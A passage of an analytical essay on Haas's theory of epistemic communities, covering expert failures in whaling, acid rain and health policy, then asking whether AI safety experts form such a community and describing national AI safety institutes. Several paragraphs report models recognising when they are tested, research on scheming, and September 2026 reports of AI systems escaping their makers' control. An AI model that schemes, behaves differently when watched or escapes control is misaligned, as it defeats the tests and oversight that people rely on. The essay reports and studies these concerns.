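Persuading a rival works where neither side can coerce the other, if experts in the rival country can reach its leaders. Either government can end such an agreement. In 1983 Reagan announced a plan for a national missile defence, and his administration later claimed that the 1972 treaty allowed much more testing than earlier presidents had thought. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists defended the treaty, as did many of the Americans who had first argued for it. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and the treaty survived. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake, but Russia could not keep the treaty in force alone.

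## When do experts in office fail to carry policy?

Most studies of epistemic communities examine experts who succeeded in shaping policy. Löblová (2016) argues in *Halted Diffusion* that this has led scholars to overestimate the influence of these communities. Some failures have already come up, such as the French officials who lost to the foreign ministry and the Italian scientists who had no full ministry to work from. The limits of the theory are clearer in cases where experts had recognised knowledge and access to decision makers but still did not get the policy they wanted.

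### Whale scientists without a vote

Antarctic whaling companies made agreements among themselves in the 1930s, and governments soon followed with their own (Gambell 1993, *International Management of Whales and Whaling*). A 1946 treaty created the International Whaling Commission and required it to base its rules on scientific findings, which its Scientific Committee supplies. But only governments vote, changing the rules takes a three-quarters majority, and any government can exempt itself from a change by objecting in time.

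For a long time the whaling states prevailed. In 1963 a panel of specialists in animal populations called for drastic cuts in the Antarctic hunt. The Commission responded by setting a catch limit so high that the fleets could not find enough whales to reach it.

The cetologists, whom Haas counted as an epistemic community, gained influence in 1974, when the International Whaling Commission adopted stricter procedures that tied catches to the condition of each whale stock. But in 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, which its Scientific Committee had not recommended. In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, Peterson (1992) considers American efforts to make other countries comply central to both decisions. The United States could, for example, refuse to import fish from countries that undermined the Commission.

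Scientists on the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee lost first to governments that wanted more whaling than the evidence supported, and later to governments that wanted less. In 1993 the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned because the Commission would not adopt a new method of calculating safe catches that the committee had unanimously recommended. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) concludes that better scientific advice helped make the Commission more conservation-minded, before the environmental movement turned it into a protectionist body.

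As advisers, the cetologists could present their views but had no power beyond persuasion. Their expertise also became less relevant because, by the 1980s, many governments had moved from asking how many whales hunters could safely take to objecting to killing whales at all. Population biology cannot settle whether that objection was right.

### Acid rain and a known bill

Haas cited the acid rain dispute between the United States and Canada as a case where leaders already know who would pay and see no reason to delegate the decision.

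Coal-burning power stations in the American Midwest released sulphur dioxide, which came down as acid rain on lakes and forests in New England and eastern Canada. About half of the acid rain in eastern Canada came from the United States, and much less travelled the other way. In 1980 the two governments promised to work towards an agreement, but Reagan's administration spent most of the decade asking for more research. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, proposed a limited programme of controls in 1983 and lost the argument in the cabinet.

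Four years later the same agency, under the same president, got most of what it wanted on ozone. One difference is that no court was forcing it to act on acid rain in 1983. Another is that Midwestern power companies and coal miners knew what they would lose from acid rain controls, while the benefits would go mainly to New Englanders and Canadians. Ozone loss threatened every region, and the costs of replacing CFCs were spread across many products.

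Scientific disagreement also contributed to the deadlock, since American and Canadian members of a joint working group drew different conclusions in 1983. But the way the deadlock ended supports Haas. In 1989 George H. W. Bush became president after promising to act, and George Mitchell of Maine, which suffered from acid rain, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Congress passed controls in 1990, and an agreement with Canada followed in 1991. Meanwhile, a ten-year federal research programme was finding less damage than many people had feared, so new evidence is a poor explanation for the change.

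### An agreement on money but not on trade

Leaders may also let experts settle one part of a policy and keep control of another. This happened with the economic settlement after the Second World War, which John Ikenberry studied. Keynes at the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury worked out most of the monetary system that 44 countries adopted at Bretton Woods in 1944. British and American officials had also agreed on much about trade. But trade policy affected farm prices, protected industries and Britain's special arrangements with its empire, and politicians and voters had firm views on these. The planned International Trade Organization was never created because the US government gave up trying to get it through Congress.

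Haas concluded from Ikenberry's study that experts could reach agreement only on matters "removed from the political whirl". He added that experts influence the form of a policy, while international power strongly affects how far states follow the experts' preferences. In the Bretton Woods negotiations, for example, Keynes wanted a much larger fund that would also put pressure on countries with trade surpluses. The United States had the surplus and would have supplied most of the money, so it insisted on something closer to White's smaller fund.

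Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross discusses, makes a similar argument. He accepts that experts may dominate technical questions but doubts that leaders learn from them about basic political ones. Cross replies that many epistemic communities work inside government, where access is not a problem. That answers the complaint that nobody listens to outsiders, but the trade officials were insiders and still failed.

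### The agency that Czech experts did not get

Health technology assessment helps public health systems decide which new drugs and devices to pay for by weighing each treatment's medical benefits against its costs and considering its ethical and social effects. By the mid-2000s most Western European countries had set up agencies to do this, but few in Central and Eastern Europe had. Poland created one in 2005. The Czech Republic never did, although it had a similar health system and a similar group of experts asking for an agency.

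Löblová's comparison of the two countries draws on interviews with 66 people involved in health policy. In each country, nearly all of them named the same ten or so experts as crucial. These experts believed that the public should pay only for treatments that work, and perhaps only for those worth their cost, and that researchers can measure both. She derived a four-step mechanism from Haas's essay: experts with shared beliefs form a community, they promote their policy, they gain bureaucratic power, and they convince the people who decide. If any step fails, the policy should fail too.

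The Polish group formed in about 2002. It trained officials from the health ministry and the national insurance fund, and some of its leading members then gained influence in the ministry. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová 2018) reports that they convinced the minister that assessment would solve two urgent problems. Poland had to comply with EU rules on how governments price and fund medicines, and it had to define a basic package of health services. A ministerial decree created the agency, and a law made it independent in 2009.

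The Czech group formed around 2011 and made quick progress at first. The health minister announced plans for an agency in 2012, but work on the law stopped when the government fell in June 2013, and the idea went no further under the next minister.

Löblová attributes the different outcomes to leaders' demand for expert advice. She found that the Polish experts were influential in a fairly routine area of policy, although Haas had expected demand to come from uncertainty. Ministers may also want experts because they face a pressing problem, need legitimacy or hope to modernise the health system. Opposition from interest groups mattered little. Organisations of patients and doctors mostly ignored the subject, and insurers cared more about their total spending. One Czech insurance official had no faith in the cost-effectiveness models because he had seen "how you can play around with those".

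A comparison that includes a failure is more informative than another study of a success, but demand is hard to observe separately from its result. A Czech minister announced an agency, which looks like demand, and the fall of the government more simply explains why the agency did not appear in 2013. Löblová's account better explains why later ministers dropped the idea.

Experts may have little authority even where assessment is well established, as Csanádi, Löblová and colleagues found in Hungary (*When health technology assessment is confidential and experts have no power*). Advocates of assessment at EU level had a different setback when the permanent network set up by a 2011 law became a formal gathering of health ministry officials instead of a working group of experts. Löblová suggests several possible reasons for the slow progress, including governments' reluctance to give up control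 over drug prices, and leaves the choice between them to later research. The EU adopted a regulation on joint assessments in 2021, and it began to apply in 2025. Researchers who end a study too early will therefore count some delays as failures.

### Divided experts and missing knowledge

Haas treated agreement as part of the definition of an epistemic community, but Cross treats it as a matter of degree and expects more cohesive communities to have more influence. She proposes measuring cohesion by how strictly a profession selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A community need not score highly on all four, and she thinks strong social ties can help members overcome disagreements about substance.

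Her evidence includes the generals and admirals on the EU's Military Committee, who told her that their similar training and careers made it easy to agree on advice. In 2005 they helped write a long-term plan for European defence, which governments accepted. The case supports her view that cohesion helps a group agree, but the governments may have accepted the plan for their own reasons.

Cholera better illustrates how division among experts can delay policy. Governments held international conferences on the disease from 1851, while scientists disagreed over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it. Cross notes that governments agreed on international sanitary rules only in the 1890s, once scientists had settled the question. Commercial interests also played a part in the division. Britain had the most shipping to lose from quarantine, and its delegates tended to favour theories that made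 quarantine unnecessary.

Cohesion does not guarantee influence, because a leader can look for advice elsewhere. Dunlop describes Jeremy Youde's research on South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" challenged the accepted understanding of AIDS. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki put people who denied that HIV causes AIDS on an advisory panel alongside mainstream scientists, and his government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. AIDS researchers lost influence even though the overwhelming majority of them agreed. The American arms controllers, by contrast, kept theirs despite serious disagreements. Cohesion probably helps, but it seems to matter less than whether the leader wants what the experts offer.

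Experts may also agree and still lack the kind of knowledge that leads governments to act. Dimitrov (2006), in *Science and international environmental policy*, compared the treaties on ozone and cross-border air pollution with forests and coral reefs, on which governments made no binding treaty. He distinguished knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences. Reliable knowledge of cross-border consequences mattered most, because governments need it to work out what they would gain from cooperating. Researchers could estimate how much forest was disappearing and explain why, but they had much less reliable evidence of how felling trees in one country harmed people in another.

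This finding fits the Mediterranean negotiations, where governments mistakenly thought that currents carried pollution from one shore to the other. Their case suggests that believing harm is shared can have the same effect as knowing it is. In the acid rain dispute, however, everyone knew that American pollution reached Canada, which gave the Canadian government a reason to cooperate but gave the American government very little reason to do so.

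Dimitrov's argument also challenges Haas. Dimitrov holds that governments cooperate when reliable information lets them calculate their interests, whereas Haas holds that they listen to experts because they cannot make that calculation. The two views are compatible if experts supply the information, as the EPA did with its estimates of cancer deaths. On that reading, uncertain governments listen to experts, but they agree to a treaty only when the experts have solid evidence of shared harm.

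### Do leaders just pick experts who agree with them?

Experts' success in office may show only that leaders appointed people who already agreed with them, a doubt that the Mediterranean case also raised.

Haas accepted that when leaders call in experts to justify a decision, the experts may do little more than work out the details, anticipate conflicts and help build a coalition. But he thought that a community's shared beliefs would outweigh the pressure on its members to say what their superiors wanted or what would help their careers. His examples include atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings on ozone even though they went against their company's immediate interests, and C. Everett Koop, Reagan's surgeon general, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to condemn it on medical grounds.

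Koop is a good example because Reagan had chosen a well-known opponent of abortion and might have expected convenient advice. But Koop only withheld his support for a position, which is easier than changing a policy. Experts also do not always keep to their original positions. In a case Dunlop mentions from her own research, a group refined its position to gain access to decision makers.

The selection objection is strongest where a leader has a policy in mind and can choose between rival groups of experts, as Mbeki did. It is weaker where the leader has a problem and the experts supply the solution. The Polish health minister could have solved his two problems in several ways, and the experts got him to do it with the kind of agency they already wanted. Kennedy's defence secretary hired analysts from RAND to bring order to the Pentagon, and they also brought arguments against missile defence.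 In both cases the leader's needs limited what the experts could achieve but do not explain which policy followed.

### Who gave the experts authority?

The other general objection is that experts in office may have too much influence, since nobody elected them. Haas reported that some critics feared handing decisions to specialists would further limit the public's access to power. Others warned that specialists in one field would neglect what other fields know, or forget what society wanted from the policy. Still others argued, more radically, that experts unknowingly pass on the assumptions of a dominant culture, so their advice only masks deeper economic forces.

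Haas thought this last argument went too far. He agreed that social conditions shape technical advice, but not that they shape all of it in the same way or permanently. He regarded ecology, for example, as more open and integrative than other kinds of expertise. As rival groups test each other's conclusions, they may gradually reduce these distortions, and careful outsiders can at least detect them. He acknowledged that politics had corrupted science in Nazi medicine and in Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics in the Soviet Union, but said that social pressure had ended both.

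Those examples do not help him much, because Nazi medicine ended with Germany's military defeat and Lysenko dominated Soviet biology until the mid-1960s. His reply also deals mainly with bias, but even unbiased experts would need some right to decide for everyone else. Haas himself wrote that even technical decisions involve "who is to get what in society and at what cost", and people elect governments to make those choices.

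When one of the agencies Löblová studied finds that a cancer drug costs too much for its benefit, some patients may go without it. Yet members of the Polish and Czech communities tended to dismiss patients' organisations as unable to understand the methods, or as proxies for drug companies. Löblová also found almost no sound research on whether these agencies improve health systems. Experts can therefore gain authority over public money without having shown that their method works. This is easier when few people outside the field are paying attention, which also makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible.

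Haas's best answer is that decision makers still make the final choice. This is reasonable where experts work by persuasion, because a minister who accepts their advice can defend it in public and lose office over it. It is much weaker for bureaucratic preemption, where the minister may sign a decision without having judged it. Elected politicians can regain some control by deciding the question of values themselves, such as how much to pay for an extra year of healthy life, and letting the experts apply that decision.

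## Do AI safety experts form an epistemic community?

AI safety experts study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and how to prevent that harm. They test AI models (the trained programs behind products such as chatbots) for dangerous abilities, examine how models work internally, and look for ways to make them behave as their developers intend.

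Whether AI safety experts form an epistemic community depends partly on whom one includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasted a broad conception of the field, which covers any harm from AI, with a common narrower one, which is mainly about catastrophes from future systems. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's framework to AI researchers and engineers in general. It argued that they had good access to decision makers, but noted doubts about whether specialists in military AI were united enough to repeat what the arms controllers had done for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

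### Shared values

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Its values come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and from the study of existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A related idea, longtermism, is the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. These are principled beliefs in Haas's sense, because they give anyone who accepts them a reason to work on AI rather than on malaria, for example.

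Ahmed and her colleagues examined four ways the community recruits members and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the debates on the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and spends the evenings reading papers posted by other members. But their definition of an epistemic community requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It omits causal beliefs and a policy enterprise, which Haas requires, so a group could meet their definition without meeting his.

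Shazeda Ahmed criticised the field more directly in an interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. She said that much of its research appears on forums without peer review, and that its aims are so loosely defined that its members can rarely show they have made a system safer. She thinks they take the spread of AI for granted and seldom have to say what society would lose if they are wrong. *Whose Safety?* (2026) also describes the field as an insular epistemic community with overlapping funders. It repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field's ideas descend from the eugenics movement.

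An idea's origins are poor evidence of what the people working on it today believe. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all were effective altruists or longtermists. Some people she knew wore the movement's merchandise but said they did not identify with it. Funding is better evidence of a common outlook. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most non-profit organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI and often have close ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving, had provided more than $205 million since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so some of this criticism comes from inside the field.

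Researchers who work on bias, privacy and other present harms usually call their subject AI ethics, and they form a network partly separate from that of AI safety researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Five per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. The camps are less separate than these figures suggest, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. Ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests a system serves, while safety researchers tend to ask whether anyone can control it. Both camps want AI to do no harm, but that aim is too vague to count as a shared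 principled belief.

### What could go wrong, and why

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of what experts agree on. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list of nominators includes China, India and Britain, but not the United States.

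The contributors hold very different views. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, thinks that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Arvind Narayanan was also a senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay series *AI safety* that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. A statement that such a mixed group could publish is therefore likely to have wide support, although the document does not claim to represent each contributor's views. The table gives the document's main findings.

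| Subject | What the contributors state | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Abilities kept improving in 2025, but unevenly | Whether progress will slow, continue or accelerate by 2030 |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop attackers |
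| Loss of control | Existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were gaining some of them | How far later systems will go, since much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and theory |
| Work | No effect yet on total employment | Whether new jobs will replace those that AI takes over |

Experts agree far more about what AI systems can already do than about what will happen next, and a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know about both. The evidence also dates quickly. Bengio and his colleagues used research published before December 2025, and in May 2026 more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the statement from that meeting, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of worse problems.

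Safety specialists are less confident than other AI researchers that people can keep control of AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in AI to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics gave it 2.9. On whether people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. Field concluded that experts broadly see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control.

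Respondents who worried least also knew least about AI safety ideas. 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain themselves better, but people who were already worried may have read more. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the averages are rough. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

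Larger surveys give very different impressions depending on their questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, later a senior adviser to Bengio's team, refused to take part because he thought the questions assumed the danger was real. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has defended its methods in its *FAQ*.

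O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked an open question instead. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, and only 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. These results show that safety specialists don't represent the views of AI researchers as a whole. They are consistent with the earlier survey, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

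More recent forecasts show how much the specialists disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Their median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity in a single catastrophe by 2100 was 10 per cent if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and 2 per cent if it advances slowly. A few months earlier, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk had estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median was 25 per cent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, even though the organisers had invited people who already took the danger seriously.

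The ozone scientists' models also gave varying results, but by 1987 the scientists broadly agreed on the chemical reaction that destroyed ozone. AI safety researchers share an account of how a capable system with the wrong goals might escape control, but they have no comparable agreement on how likely that is.

### Do evaluations settle arguments?

The field's main tool is the model evaluation, in which researchers give a model a set of tasks, or try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, and record what it does. Nearly all developers of advanced models use evaluations. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

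Experts still disagree about what the test results show. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test performance does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, found that one of Anthropic's Claude models remarked on being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. Ozone scientists also had trouble with their instruments, but measuring ozone did not change how it behaved.

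*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) questions the research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. It compares this work with experiments in the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language, until closer study suggested that researchers had read too much into the animals' signs. The paper warns that researchers who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret what models do, especially when most of the studies come from a small group of people who know one another. The warning about motives and method is fair, but it does not show that the findings are wrong.

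Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm a model can do depends on who uses it and where. If they are right, testing a model by itself cannot establish that it is safe.

AI safety experts accept evaluations as a way to find dangerous abilities, but not as a way to show that a system is safe. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a test, few experts will deny that it has the ability. If it fails, they may suspect that the model could tell it was being tested or that the researchers did not try hard enough. If it deceives its testers, experts may disagree about whether it meant to.

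The field also has no agreed place to settle these disputes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Many researchers post their findings online instead. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has listed other reasons colleagues gave him for avoiding academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but it doesn't explain avoiding outside criticism afterwards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that the field risks becoming a monoculture and proposes that researchers share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing so that outsiders can check their claims.

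By Haas's behavioural test, members of an epistemic community should leave the policy debate if the evidence turns against them. In her interview, Ahmed wondered what people who expected AI to transform the world within three to five years would say when that time was up. The community has not yet faced that test, because AI systems have rapidly become more capable, as its members had predicted.

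### Agreement on research but not on rules

The Singapore Consensus shows how much experts can agree on when they leave government policy aside. Its contributors included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, along with academics and officials. They grouped research priorities under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and helping society withstand the failures that still occur. These include harder tests of AI systems' hacking ability, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

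The organisers looked for subjects on which rivals could cooperate without giving up much, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aircraft safety. They excluded research on AI policy and stated that the Consensus was not a policy document. The participants did call for stronger incentives and accountability, but not for any particular law. Bengio and colleagues also make no policy recommendations.

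The agreement soon breaks down over what governments should do. Roytburg and Miller note that both safety and ethics researchers supported a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later, many leading scientists and heads of AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The one-sentence statement proposed no measures, which helps explain why people who opposed a pause could sign it.

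Experts also disagree about licensing. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and others, including several who later served on the Singapore steering committee, argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective.

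Surveys show a similar division over how fast to develop AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing it as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour. When Field asked when people should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", but the sample as a whole had no consensus. Ahmed also found the safety community divided over regulation. Some members wanted to stop development until proper safeguards existed, while others concentrated on narrower dangers such as biological weapons.

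AI safety experts have a policy enterprise, because they work on a common set of practical problems. They disagree mainly about causal beliefs. Many agree on what the problems are, but few agree on which policies would work.

### One community or several?

AI safety experts are best described as several overlapping epistemic communities that share a research field. Ahmed and her colleagues are right that one group has common values, institutions and donors. But that group is much smaller than the set of experts who advise governments on AI, and its members disagree about what to do. Some agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods, so they want to stop its development. Others joined AI companies because they think careful developers can make it safe. Each camp has its own policy and a theory of why it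 would work, so each comes closer to Haas's definition than the whole field does.

One could also call AI safety a research field with no shared policy, like the professions in Haas's grid. That description fits the Singapore participants fairly well, except that many of them strongly want governments to act. They are more like the central bankers of the 1980s, who agreed on the danger of a bank run but had no common plan to prevent one. If Haas's theory holds, experts like these can lead governments towards more testing and research. When a government appoints an AI safety expert, one can predict little about whether it will favour a pause or a licence without knowing which camp the expert belongs to.

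### Experts who work for the companies

Many leading AI safety experts work for the companies that any new rules would bind, and with good reason, since those companies own the most advanced models and the computers needed to study them. The main ozone researchers, by contrast, worked mostly for universities and public agencies. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the ozone case. Its writers listed universities, non-profits and other independent employers, and AI companies took part as reviewers.

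Chemical companies employed atmospheric scientists too, some of whom stood by findings that hurt their employer. Their position was easier in one respect, because others could still have measured the ozone if a company had silenced its own scientists. An AI company can withhold both its researchers' findings and the model they studied. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. The published research may therefore give an incomplete picture even if researchers report their findings honestly.

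It is also harder to tell whether a company's experts are independent. A DuPont chemist who confirmed that CFCs destroyed ozone was plainly hurting sales of a DuPont product. An AI researcher who warns that the next model could be catastrophic may help advertise it, because the warning implies the model will be powerful and that a responsible company should build it first. Transformer calls this safety-washing. Support for a specific rule that would cost the employer money is better evidence of independence than a general warning.

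Company jobs give experts a kind of influence that the ozone scientists lacked. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. *Whose Safety?* says the AI safety community's ideas about catastrophe shaped these documents, and objects that companies wrote them without consulting the public. An expert who drafts one can decide which abilities a company must test for before it releases a model, much as an official who drafts a rule can preempt a decision. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and the company's managers can change them.

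## What posts do AI safety experts hold in national governments?

Governments have recruited AI safety experts mainly through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

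The influence of these experts depends on what they believe and on whether the body they work for coordinates or regulates. They also need enough staff and money to learn things that other officials don't know, and some say in foreign policy to influence other states. Their influence lasts only if the next government keeps the body. The table compares ten bodies on these points.

| Body | Powers | People | Staff and money | Say in foreign policy | Changes of government |
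|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Coordinative; companies submit models voluntarily | Acting head runs its parent agency | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Little of its own | Survived January 2025 with a new name and aims |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Coordinative; no legal right to test models | Technical specialists, some from AI companies | Over 100 technical staff (year to March 2026); £120 million extra (October 2026) | Briefs the prime minister and is preparing standards for the G20 | Survived a change of party in 2024 and a new prime minister in 2026 |
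| European Union: AI Office | Regulatory | Commission officials and technical specialists | More than 125 staff in the whole office (2025) | Supports the Commission in international talks | New Commission in December 2024 under the same president |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Coordinative; runs no tests itself | Senior academics, several of whom warn of catastrophe | No visible staff or budget of its own (June 2025) | Representing China abroad is its main function | Untested |
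| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Coordinative | First director came from an insurance company | Part of a government IT agency (since February 2024) | Technical cooperation | New prime ministers in 2024 and 2025, from the same party |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Coordinative | University researchers | S$50 million for its host centre (2022) | Technical cooperation | Untested; same ruling party |
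| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Coordinative; a ministry enforces the AI law | Researchers under a professor of information security | About 30 staff planned (November 2024) | Technical cooperation | Survived a change of party in June 2025 |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Coordinative | Officials and academic researchers | C$50 million over five years (November 2024) | Technical cooperation | New prime minister in March 2025, from the same party |
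| France: National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Coordinative network | Staff of existing public bodies | No separate legal body (January 2025) | Technical cooperation | New prime minister in September 2025 under the same president |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Coordinative network | Researchers at existing institutions | About ₹200 million for safe AI in the national AI programme (March 2024) | Technical cooperation | Untested; same prime minister |

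### The United States

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The institute could not make rules. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked in the White House on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and some of the technical staff came from AI safety research.

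The institute was little more than a year old when Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and, within hours, rescinded Biden's order. Kelly resigned soon afterwards, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

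Singer and colleagues saw some reason for optimism because the center kept many of its core functions. In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) considers the renaming a substantive change because it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Both judgements can be right, since staff can test a model for dangerous abilities under any name, but their superiors decide what the tests are for and what happens to the results.

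In April 2026 a new CAISI director lost the job within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior research posts in the Navy and at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer who directs NIST, became acting head while he looked for a successor, and the department expected to name one within weeks.

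Both men were qualified to run a technical office, but neither had made his career in AI safety. A capable administrator from another field may protect the staff and their budget but has no particular reason to push for the policies AI safety experts want.

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By then the center had its third name, the Center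 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent head, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices.

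Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings the technology industry disliked. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both groups may be right, because experts with access to the president can persuade him more easily but are also easier for him to silence. The details of the move are uncertain because accounts of it rely on unnamed officials, but the vacancy and the end of publication are better established.

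The timing partly fits Haas's account of shocks. In September 2026 there were alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and the administration wanted the center's officials closer. But Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and he put a White House task force with no legal authority, rather than the center, in charge of AI policy.

The center lacks legal duties like those that protected the EPA's and NASA's work on ozone. Officials who disliked the ozone work could argue against it in cabinet but couldn't easily block its publication. The center's reports seem to have depended on its superiors' willingness to publish them.

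In the United States, an election weakened the AI safety community's influence over the institute, though Haas thought it would take a crisis to weaken a community in office. The institute and much of its work have survived, because no failed prediction discredited its researchers and the government still wants models tested. Haas expected lasting influence only from a community that had consolidated its power, however, and fourteen months gave this one little time to do so.

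### Britain

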